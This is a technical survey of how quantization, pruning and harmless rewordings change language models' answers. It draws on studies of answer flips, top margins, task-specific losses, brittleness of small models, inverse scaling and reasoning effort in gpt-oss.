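In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared chat models of 6 to 70 billion parameters with quantized copies on seven tests. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The 13.6% came from an 8-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which also lost 2.4 points of accuracy because more answers became wrong than became right. An 8-bit version of a 6-billion-parameter Yi model kept its MMLU score of exactly 62.95%, even though 3.6% of its answers flipped.

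Flips were more common on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, at roughly 12% to 30%. Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% at both 16 and 8 bits, though 12.4% of its answers flipped. At 4 bits, 31.7% flipped and the score fell by 19 points, so most of those flips were from right to wrong. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gained a point at 4 bits, though 18.3% of its answers flipped. Flips may be so frequent on GSM8K because its solutions are many tokens long, and one changed token early on can change the rest of the solution.

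#### Top margin

Dutta and colleagues explain flips by the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choice of answer. Quantization shifts the probabilities slightly. If a model gives option A 40% and option B 38%, a small shift can swap them, but if A has 90%, the answer is safe. (Changes in wording also mostly flip low-margin answers, according to *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026).)

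This doesn't yet explain why the score stays almost the same. A model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Any change spoils a right answer, too, while a wrong answer has to land on the one correct option. The balance is

change in score = (1 − a) · w · q − a · r

where *a* is the original score, *r* the share of right answers that change, *w* the share of wrong answers that change, and *q* the share of those changed wrong answers that become right.

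For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the average top margin was 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers therefore changed more easily. At 4 bits, 13.2% of them changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. On a test of 1,000 questions, these rates work out as follows:

- The original model gets 632 questions right, and 32 of those answers become wrong.
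- It gets 368 wrong, and 49 of those answers change. About 24 become right and 25 move to another wrong option.
- The quantized model gets 632 − 32 + 24 = 624 right.

Of the 56 answers that flip, 32 go from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, so the score falls by only 8. If the 49 wrong answers that changed had landed on the other three options at random, only 16 would have become right and the score would have fallen by 16. The correct option must often have been the model's close second choice. The two kinds of flip need not cancel exactly, and accuracy did fall a little in most of the 4-bit comparisons.

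Whether users would notice is less certain. When GPT-4 graded free-form replies out of ten, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 at 4 bits, but the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons, each of a compressed model with its original on one task. The median share of flipped answers was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Singh also calculates that showing a compressed copy is within two points of its original typically takes about 2,160 MMLU questions. Differences of a point or two in the results below therefore mean little.

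### Predicting how many choices change

Developers often publish only an average measure of how far compression moved a model's probabilities. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how to turn such a measure into a number of changed choices. The paper counts every position in a text where the model's first choice of next token changes, whether or not the change makes an answer wrong. The best predictor was total variation:

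TV = (1/T) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |pₜ(v) − qₜ(v)|

share of first choices that change ≈ 1.05 × TV

Here pₜ(v) is the original model's probability for token *v* at position *t*, qₜ(v) is the compressed model's, and T is the number of positions. Suppose the original model gives three tokens 50%, 30% and 20%, and the compressed model gives them 45%, 37% and 18%. The differences add up to 14 points, and half of that is 7. Both models still rank the same token first at this position, but if the average over a whole text were 7%, the top-ranked token would change at about 7% of positions.

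Felicio tested 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models. The ratio of the share of changed choices to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. KL divergence, the more commonly published measure, works less well because its relationship to the share of changed choices varies with the model and the text. A small disturbance changes top margins in proportion to its size but changes KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size, so the share of changed choices is about κ√KL, where κ ranges from 0.13 to 0.57.

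The total-variation rule also passed most of the tests that Felicio had specified in advance. On a new set of Python programs, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. The rule mostly held for three models from outside the study, but the ratio fell to 0.91 on code for one of them.

The rule predicts how many of a model's choices compression will change, but not the effect on accuracy, which depends heavily on which choices change. Felicio compared two pruned copies of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that had nearly the same share of changed choices on GSM8K. The copy made by magnitude pruning lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one made with Wanda gained 4.8 points.

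### Which tasks lose most

#### Reasoning

Srivastava and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models at 16 bits and quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ, as part of a study of 72 small models. The sorting score is the average over six tests in which a model had to put 8, 16 or 32 random numbers in order, with no credit for a partly sorted list.

| Parameters | GSM8K, 16 → 4 bits | ARC-Challenge, 16 → 4 bits | Sorting, 16 → 4 bits |
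|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 46.8 → 34.6 | 44.3 → 37.6 | 2.6 → 1.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 70.0 → 64.9 | 73.8 → 70.3 | 29.1 → 21.1 |
| 3 billion | 84.7 → 81.8 | 83.7 → 80.9 | 39.9 → 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 91.8 → 90.6 | 90.5 → 89.2 | 57.7 → 33.7 |
| 14 billion | 94.3 → 94.7 | 93.4 → 93.2 | 74.6 → 69.6 |
| 32 billion | 95.4 → 95.7 | 95.3 → 95.2 | 87.2 → 87.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model loses 1 point on GSM8K and 24 on sorting. Much of the sorting loss comes from lists that include negative numbers. On lists of eight, the model's score falls from 90% to 15% with negative numbers, but only from 94% to 81% without them. The larger drop suggests a specific fault with minus signs, or answers in a format that the automatic grader couldn't read. On lists of positive numbers, the loss is 11 points, or about 0.47 in log-odds, compared with 0.14 for GSM8K, so the sorting test's greater difficulty doesn't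 explain the difference.

Pruning did far more harm than quantization. The next table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The pruned version had two of every four weights set to zero and was then trained by distillation on 13 billion tokens.

| Test | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Half the weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 51.9 |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 67.1 | 66.8 | – | 35.2 |
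| MR-GSM8K (finding and explaining errors in solutions) | 24.2 | 23.3 | – | 0 |
| Sorting | 60.1 | 60.9 | 55.7 | 15.9 |

The 4-bit version takes up 5.4 gigabytes instead of 15, so quantization saved more space than removing half the weights could, and it lost much less accuracy. If anything, the GSM8K row makes pruning look less harmful than it is, because developers mostly used GSM8K itself to retrain the pruned models in the study. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life, those models often wrote nonsense and scored close to zero. Guessing would have scored 20% to 25%, so the low scores reflect the models' failure to give usable answers and don't measure what they still knew. The zero on MR-GSM8K may have the same cause.

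#### Choosing an answer and writing one

A pruned model can often recognize a correct answer that it can no longer produce. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used questions that a model had answered correctly both as multiple choice and in its own words. After pruning, the model frequently failed to produce the answer but still chose it from a list. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* similarly found that models with whole layers removed, after some retraining, recovered up to 90% of their original performance on classification tests but much less on GSM8K and programming. They had lost basic skills such as arithmetic and balancing parentheses.

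*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes another problem with pruned reasoning models. They often reach the right answer, then repeat themselves until they hit the output limit without giving it as their final answer. A multiple-choice exam would not detect any of this damage.

#### Six abilities in very small models

Rahimov (2026), in *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested seven models with 1 to 4 billion parameters at 16 bits and in 4-bit NF4. The table shows the relative loss from quantization, where negative numbers are gains. The multilingual row leaves out two models whose original scores were too low to compare.

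| Ability and test | Median loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 19% | 12% to 23% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12% | −6% to 57% |
| Mathematics in English (GSM8K) | 4% | −3% to 18% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 3% | −2% to 9% |
| Everyday inference (HellaSwag) | 2% | 2% to 5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 1% | −1% to 12% |

ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests, so guessing hides some of the loss. Correcting for guessing doesn't close the gap: for one model, SmolLM2, it raises the HellaSwag loss only from 2.4% to 3.7%. The order of the tasks also varies a lot from model to model, and Rahimov ran each test once, so only the contrast between the top and bottom of the table is reliable.

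#### Long texts and stored facts

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Quantized to 8 bits, the models lost less than a point on average. At 4 bits they lost 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4. The loss was largest on finding items in a long text, and it grew with the text's length, reaching an average of 23 points at 128,000 tokens with the worst method. The researchers suspect that rounding errors build up in the part of the calculation that tracks each token's position.

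Stored facts seem to survive 4-bit rounding better than pruning. Dutta and colleagues found that the TriviaQA score of the base 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell only from 82.2% to 81.0%, whereas recall was the first ability to decline when Jin and colleagues pruned models. If a model stores about 2 bits of facts per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, 4-bit weights may still have room for them. When Mekala and colleagues had models write short biographies, accuracy at 4 bits fell by only 1 to 2 points. The largest losses were for very well-known subjects, the opposite of what we would expect if quantization erased rare facts first. But scores for obscure subjects were already low, and most of the drop came from models declining to give any checkable facts.

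#### Other languages

When Mekala and colleagues hid items in texts in 26 languages, models quantized to 4 bits lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. With NF4, models lost 8.4 points in languages with little text online but 14 in better-resourced languages other than English, so scarcity of text alone doesn't determine the size of the loss.

The pattern is stronger in smaller models. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) rounded models with about 3 billion parameters to 3 bits. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports losses of at most 5.4% in English but severe losses in several other languages. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba on an exam where guessing would give 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that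 the model gave unusable answers, more than that it lacked knowledge.

Quantized models may lose more in other languages partly because the calibration text is often in English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) got the best predictions by calibrating on several languages, and found GPTQ more sensitive to this choice than AWQ. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no extra loss in other languages for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and calibrating in those languages didn't help. The larger model may have tolerated more quantization error.

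#### Code

The evidence on code is mixed. Rahimov's programming results range from a 6% gain to a 57% loss, though HumanEval has only 164 problems. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025) found that 4-bit AWQ models wrote Python with 6% fewer quality problems than the originals, but it counted faults such as poor maintainability, which don't show whether a program gives the right result. Earlier work cited in *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) suggests that the risk is small at 8 bits.

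### Do small models tolerate quantization less?

Within a family, smaller models usually lose more from quantization. In the Qwen2.5 table, the GSM8K drop at 4 bits is 0.51 in log-odds at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.23 at 1.5 billion, 0.21 at 3 billion and 0.14 at 7 billion. The two largest models in the table lose nothing. The trend holds in log-odds, so it isn't just an effect of the large models scoring near the maximum. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also compared 8 bits with 4. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 21.3% to 12.8%, and the 32-billion one from 73.1% to 72.7%.

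In Dutta and colleagues' study, 4-bit NF4-type rounding also affected the smaller model more, flipping 10.7% of MMLU answers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 5.7% in the 70-billion-parameter one. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that heavy quantization lowers models' accuracy and makes them write longer reasoning, most of all in smaller models and on harder tests.

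Harder tests can expose a loss in larger models too. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) rounded a 32-billion-parameter model's weights, activations and stored context to 4 bits. The model lost nothing on GSM8K, 1.4 points on MATH-500, and 4.2 points, or about five problems, on a set of 120 competition problems.

However, a model of any size can fail badly with a particular quantization method. With NF4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 59 points on Mekala and colleagues' multilingual search task, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained 0.6. Averaged over all their tasks, the same Llama model lost 32 points and the 8-billion-parameter version gained slightly.

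When memory is limited, a compressed larger model is often a better choice than an uncompressed smaller one. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at 4 bits takes up 9.4 gigabytes and scores 94.7% on GSM8K and 69.6% on sorting. The 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 15 gigabytes and scores 91.8% and 57.7%.

### Compressed models and models trained small

Training a small model from scratch develops its skills within a limited capacity and favours those needed most often. One-shot compression disrupts a model that learned with more capacity, with no further training to reorganize what it learned. The compressed model may therefore lose common skills that a model trained at the smaller size would have learned. Quantization also leaves the number of layers and the width unchanged, so it can't test whether small models fail because they have too few layers or are too narrow.

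Retraining a compressed model can repair some of its losses. Thomas added small corrections for each language, equal to 0.12% of the model's parameters. For languages in non-Latin scripts, these reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in perplexity, but on a multilingual exam they recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy. Felicio found that Gemma 3 models trained with the rounding in place changed 55% to 77% as many token choices as models rounded after training.

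Pruned models can need a lot of retraining. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes cutting a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion parameters, then retraining it by distillation from the original on 63 billion tokens. The best pruned candidate depended on whether coding or everyday reasoning had priority, so the choice of what to remove can itself make the losses uneven across tasks.

Pruned models may not fully recover even after long retraining. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* examined a model that still had trouble with simple arithmetic after losing layers and then training on nearly 100 billion tokens. In *ReCal* (2026), retraining on written solutions restored only part of pruned models' ability in competition mathematics, and many answers still reached the length limit after a further round of distillation. Choosing which parts to prune with the later retraining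 in mind improved the final results.

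## Why small models fail on some simple questions

A small model may solve a problem and then get it wrong when someone changes a number, adds an irrelevant sentence or swaps two items in a list. A brittle failure is a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right in an equivalent or harder form. If the model gets the question wrong however it is worded, it lacks the knowledge or skill. When a model's top two answers are nearly tied, quantization can change which one it gives, and rewording the question can do the same even if the weights are unchanged.

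### Checking whether an item is in a list

Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, looked for such failures on the simplest question they could think of, which was whether an item is in a short list. For example, they asked whether the set of Hearts, Diamonds, Clubs and Spades contains North. The researchers built 22 sets of four words or numbers. They asked about each item in a set, then removed the item and asked again. For sets whose items belong together, they also asked about an item from another set. They tried every order of the items and 2,880 wordings, two thirds of them snippets of Python code. They asked each model 8.7 million questions and required one-word answers.

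| Model | Wrong answers | False "yes" for a removed item | False "yes" for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.33% | 5.72% | 4.36% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.53% | 1.54% | 0.59% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 1.49% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.53% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.54% | 0.07% | 0.08% |

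The 3-billion-parameter model makes ten times as many mistakes as the 8-billion one. Above 8 billion, size hardly helps, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama does as well as either of the 70-billion ones and better than Mistral's model. But the smaller Llama 3.1 model sometimes reports an item that isn't there, which the larger one almost never does, so most of the larger model's mistakes are probably items it overlooked.

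Irrelevant details changed the models' answers. Llama 3.3 correctly said that a list of Hearts, Clubs and Spades did not contain East, but said that it did when Spades came before Clubs. Most models wrongly answered "yes" more often about an item that had been removed from the list, which usually resembled the remaining items, than about one from outside the original list. Hergert and colleagues call this semantic leakage. Some models did better when the question gave the list first, and others when it named the item first. Only the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models made closely similar mistakes, so a wording that works for one model may fail for another.

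### The same question in several wordings

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, tested up to 21 models on reworded questions from six benchmarks. The models ranged from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One model wrote the new wordings, and others threw out those that changed the meaning. The researchers call the share of wordings that a model answers correctly the question's accessibility, A. For *k* wordings drawn at random, they calculate two averages over all questions:

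all *k* answers right = average of Aᵏ

at least one answer right = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Suppose one model answers every question correctly in 80% of its wordings, and another answers 80% of the questions correctly in all wordings and the rest in none. Both average 80%. If each question is asked in five random wordings, the first model gets all five right on 33% of questions and at least one right on nearly all of them, while the second scores 80% on both measures. The first model is better for someone who can check an answer and try again, while the second is better for a program that uses every answer unchecked.

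Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, have almost the same average accessibility on MMLU but differ in how consistently they answer reworded questions. When each question is worded five ways, Llama 3 scores 10.0 points higher than Llama 3.1 on getting all five right and 9.3 points lower on getting at least one right.

On GSM8K's word problems, the median model scores 93.8% with the original wordings. It solves 77.8% of the problems in every wording tried and 97.8% in at least one. To see how this spread changes with model size, Faghih and colleagues compared each Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 model with the next larger one in its family. The table gives the averages for the smaller and larger models in these pairs. Its last two columns give the shifts in log-odds, first for accuracy and then for the share of problems solved in every wording.

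| Test | Accuracy | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Shift, accuracy | Shift, every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.0 → 94.6 | 67.7 → 81.0 | 95.7 → 97.8 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| MATH-500 | 82.5 → 90.7 | 64.8 → 77.3 | 91.8 → 95.9 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 67.2 → 75.3 | 47.0 → 56.1 | 85.8 → 90.4 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 69.7 → 76.3 | 50.5 → 60.6 | 80.6 → 84.1 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
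| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 41.7 → 50.9 | 15.5 → 22.5 | 71.1 → 76.9 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

On GSM8K, the smaller model of a pair trails the larger by 7 points in accuracy and by 13 points in the share of problems it solves in every wording. The second gap is wider mostly because solving every wording is a stricter standard. In log-odds, the two gaps are similar on all five tests, so the 13-point gap doesn't by itself show that the smaller model is much less dependable than its accuracy suggests.

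The 77.8% is probably too low. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 2.3% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If 2.3% of the rewordings had changed the problem, about one problem in seven would include at least one faulty wording, and even a perfect model could fail on those problems. Answers also vary a little between identical runs. When the researchers ran Qwen3 8B a second time with the same prompts and settings, accessibility changed for 11.6% of the problems.

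Models still change their answers more often when a question is reworded than when it is repeated in the same words. In a separate experiment, four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings, five times per wording. This pattern appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, two answers disagreed 17.2% of the time when the wordings differed and 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same.

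### Typos, padding and added sentences

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made rougher changes to questions from six multiple-choice exams. They added typos, deleted short words such as "the", split or joined words, and inserted extra spaces. They also padded both ends of the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and reworded the questions. The table shows the points lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the exams.

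| Model | Changes to words | Padding | Added material | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

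Changing words lowers every model's score by a similar amount, including the two commercial models, which were among the strongest available in late 2025. The effect of padding varies far more between models. A few stray characters can lower the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by 22 points, twice the drop for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model loses less from padding than the 8-billion-parameter one, so size isn't the only factor. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. For Claude Opus 4.5, written reasoning reduced the average loss from the worst word changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

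Rewording questions can change many of a model's answers while lowering its accuracy only slightly because, as with quantization, changes from right to wrong are mostly offset by changes from wrong to right. In Faghih and colleagues' results on MMLU, the median model answered 37% of questions correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 versions of 100 grade-school math problems, altered to varying degrees, and tested four models on them. One was Microsoft's phi4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The others were commercial models of undisclosed size. The scores are percentages correct, with heavily altered problems counting more.

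| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Longer background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

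Phi4-mini loses 25 points when the text is full of errors, but irrelevant sentences don't affect it. GPT-4o mini is hurt more by irrelevant sentences than by errors. Conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the problem and use a different operation, hurt all four models. Measured in log-odds, they hurt o4-mini, the strongest model, the most, with a drop of 2.0 compared with 0.7 for phi4-mini.

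Golsefid also tested whether models would point out that a question has no answer. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, phi4-mini recognized this 47% of the time. The commercial models did so only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise worked through the arithmetic and gave a number. Another model graded the answers, and the test included few problems, but the difference is large.

### Two tests from 2024

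*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is one of two older papers that made brittle failures widely known. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, which gave 50 versions of the same 100-problem test. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored over 12 points higher on its best version of the test than on its worst, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher.

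A model with a fixed 80% chance of solving each problem would show a range of about 18 points over 50 such tests, so that spread alone doesn't show that some versions are harder than others. The spread does prove that changing names and numbers flips individual answers. Better evidence of a systematic effect is that 21 of 25 models scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. The drop was larger for Gemma 2 9B and several small Phi models, and negligible for both GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

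Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Scores fell by up to 65%, and even the strongest models of the time did much worse. Two years later, Golsefid used the same 100 problems and found that irrelevant sentences lowered o4-mini's score by only 1.4 points and didn't lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's at all. Her test wasn't an exact repeat, because she used different sentences, but the weakness is clearly no longer universal.

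*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a single riddle. Alice has some number of brothers and sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. Smaller models almost never solved it. GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time and another almost never, although only the numbers of siblings differed. On the version it failed, it was wrong so consistently that taking the most common of many answers wouldn't have helped. The accuracy of two early reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still varied between versions of the riddle. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results are best read as describing the models of that time.

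### Why a harmless change alters the answer

Small top margins are the simplest explanation, and Faghih and colleagues came closest to isolating their effect. They ran four models twice on the same GSM8K prompts, always choosing the most probable token. Tiny variations in the computation still changed 1.2% to 2.3% of the results on reworded problems. Nothing else differed between the runs, so two tokens must have been nearly tied somewhere in those answers. Rewording changes more answers, presumably because it moves the probabilities further. None of these studies measured top margins across model sizes, but Dutta and colleagues found that the same kind of rounding flipped about twice as many answers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as in the 70-billion-parameter version, which would fit narrower margins in the smaller model.

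A model may also rely on phrasing it saw in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by changing only the names in a problem or only the numbers. New names had little effect. New numbers lowered scores more, even though they stayed in a similar range and the solution steps were the same. That suggests models had partly learned particular problems, or that some numbers make the arithmetic harder. In Faghih and colleagues' GSM8K data, smaller and larger models alike scored about 2 points higher on the original wording than on the average over all wordings. On MMLU, the original wording had no advantage. Familiar phrasing therefore seems to help little on these tests, and to help small models no more than large ones.

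Adding irrelevant sentences to a question tests for distraction alone, because the question still contains everything the model needs. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues) measured how strongly models favour tokens just because they appeared earlier in the prompt, using two older model families with 14 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens.

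Splitting words into tokens causes a different kind of trouble, because a typo or an extra space can turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. The word changes in *Brittlebench* test this effect but don't isolate it, since a typo can also make a word harder to recognize. Tokenization can't explain the failures on the Alice riddle. Nezhurina and colleagues asked control questions about the same family in nearly the same words, such as how many girls there are in total. That question has the same answer as the riddle, and the models handled it well. They could read the text and add the numbers, but often failed to work out who counts as the brother's sister.

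Sometimes the grading program can't read an answer and counts it as wrong. Hergert and colleagues found that only 0.14% of all replies were unusable for this reason. Even if all of these had come from the 3-billion-parameter model, they would account for 1 percentage point of its 5.3% error rate, so the model really did give wrong answers about four-item lists.

### Are small models especially brittle?

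Brittle failures are most common on questions a model can only just answer. If a model has a probability *p* of answering any wording of a question correctly, it gets exactly one of two wordings right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That probability is 50% when *p* is 50%, 18% when *p* is 90% and 2% when *p* is 99%. It is also near zero for questions far too hard for the model.

Faghih and colleagues' benchmarks largely follow this curve. On TruthfulQA, where the median model scores 49%, the outcome depends on the wording for 55% of questions. That share is 20% on GSM8K, where the median score is 94%, and 6% on the obscure facts of SimpleQA, where the median score is 3%.

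Small models are therefore brittle on easier questions than large models are. On a simple list or a grade-school problem, a small model may be right 90% of the time while a larger model from the same family is right 99% of the time, and people notice the errors because the question looks trivial. On harder questions, the large model can be the brittle one. When asked how many sisters Alice's brother has, small models were consistently wrong, while GPT-4 was right or wrong depending on the numbers in the question.

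Small models have more brittle failures on easy questions than larger ones, but in most of these experiments the excess is about what their lower accuracy would predict. The results therefore don't support the claim that brittleness is particular to small models. The clearest exceptions are padding in the two 8-billion-parameter models and typos in phi4-mini. These exceptions differ from model to model, which suggests that training is as much a cause as size.

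### Problems on which smaller models win

On some problems, larger models do worse. Researchers call this inverse scaling and mostly link it to training models to predict the next word, according to Communications of the ACM. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for inverse scaling in 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. He tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and compared models of up to 10 billion with models of at least 70 billion. The smaller models did better on 115 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28 points, while the larger models did better on 715 (48%).

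Hakim suspected that writing longer responses leads large models away from the right answer. On the 115 problems, large models wrote an average of 202 tokens, compared with 127 for small models. He then gave three small and four larger models the same problems and asked them to be brief.

| Prompt | Small models | Larger models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
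| Final answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

Shorter answers cut the small models' lead by two thirds. The larger models moved ahead on two of the five benchmarks, by 8 points on grade-school math and 16 points on science questions. They did better when they gave a short explanation than when they gave none, so some reasoning helped.

The experiment doesn't establish that long answers were the cause. Hakim chose these problems because the larger models had done badly on them with one particular prompt. If those failures were partly due to that prompt's wording, almost any new prompt would have raised the larger models' scores, and he didn't test a new wording that left answer length unchanged. The two reversals also come from only 13 math problems and 11 science problems.

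The brief prompt also changed the answer format. In three of the benchmarks, the grading program marked a multiple-choice answer wrong if it found no letter, but the brief prompt asked for a letter and the ordinary prompt didn't. A manual check found that the program had read 98.5% of 200 sampled replies correctly, though replies to these problems may have been less typical. On the yes-or-no benchmark, where the ordinary prompt already required a bare "Yes" or "No", brevity didn't narrow the gap. Hakim explains this by saying that those questions need some elaboration, but a format problem on the other tests would produce the same pattern.

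The size comparison is also flawed. The paper counts 11 models as having at least 70 billion parameters but lists only four, and two of the four models it calls "large" in the brevity experiment have 32 and 67 billion. Some of the 7.7% is probably real, since the much weaker phi4-mini also outscores GPT-4o mini when a problem contains irrelevant sentences. It is still unclear how much of the 7.7% comes from long answers.

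## What longer reasoning, retrieval and tools give back

Each proposed cause of the uneven drop suggests a remedy, so trying the remedy tests the cause. If a small model does badly because it lacks facts, supplying the facts should bring its performance close to that of a larger model from the same family. If it needs more rounds of computation than its layers provide, longer written reasoning should help. The larger model has to get the same help in these tests, because almost any model improves with a search engine.

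### Reasoning effort in gpt-oss

OpenAI ran both gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The table gives the smaller model's shortfall at each setting, in points and then in log-odds.

| Test | Low | Medium | High | Log-odds, low | Log-odds, medium | Log-odds, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 13.3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| AIME 2024, no tools | 14.2 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
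| SWE-bench Verified | 10.5 | −0.6 | 1.7 | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10.3 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| MMLU | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | 14.4 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| HealthBench Hard | 13.8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | – | – | – |

On AIME 2025, the gap between the two models nearly disappears at high effort. Both score above 91%, so a ceiling effect explains some of this, but the gap also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.54 at low effort to 0.11 at high effort. On AIME 2024, the log-odds gap is as large at high effort as at low effort. Averaging the two years' scores, which gives 60 problems instead of 30, produces log-odds gaps of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.35 at low, medium and high effort. Longer reasoning probably helps the smaller model more than the larger one in mathematics, but by less than the 2025 scores suggest. The evidence from bug-fixing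 is stronger, because SWE-bench is a much larger test and the gap is close to zero at both medium and high effort.

On the science questions, the broad exam and the customer-service test, both models improve with more reasoning effort and the gap between them stays about the same. On HealthBench Hard the gap grows. The larger model's score rises from 22.8 to 30.0, while the smaller model's rises from 9.0 to 12.9 and then falls to 10.8. A lack of medical knowledge could explain why more reasoning helps the smaller model so little, though OpenAI didn't test this.

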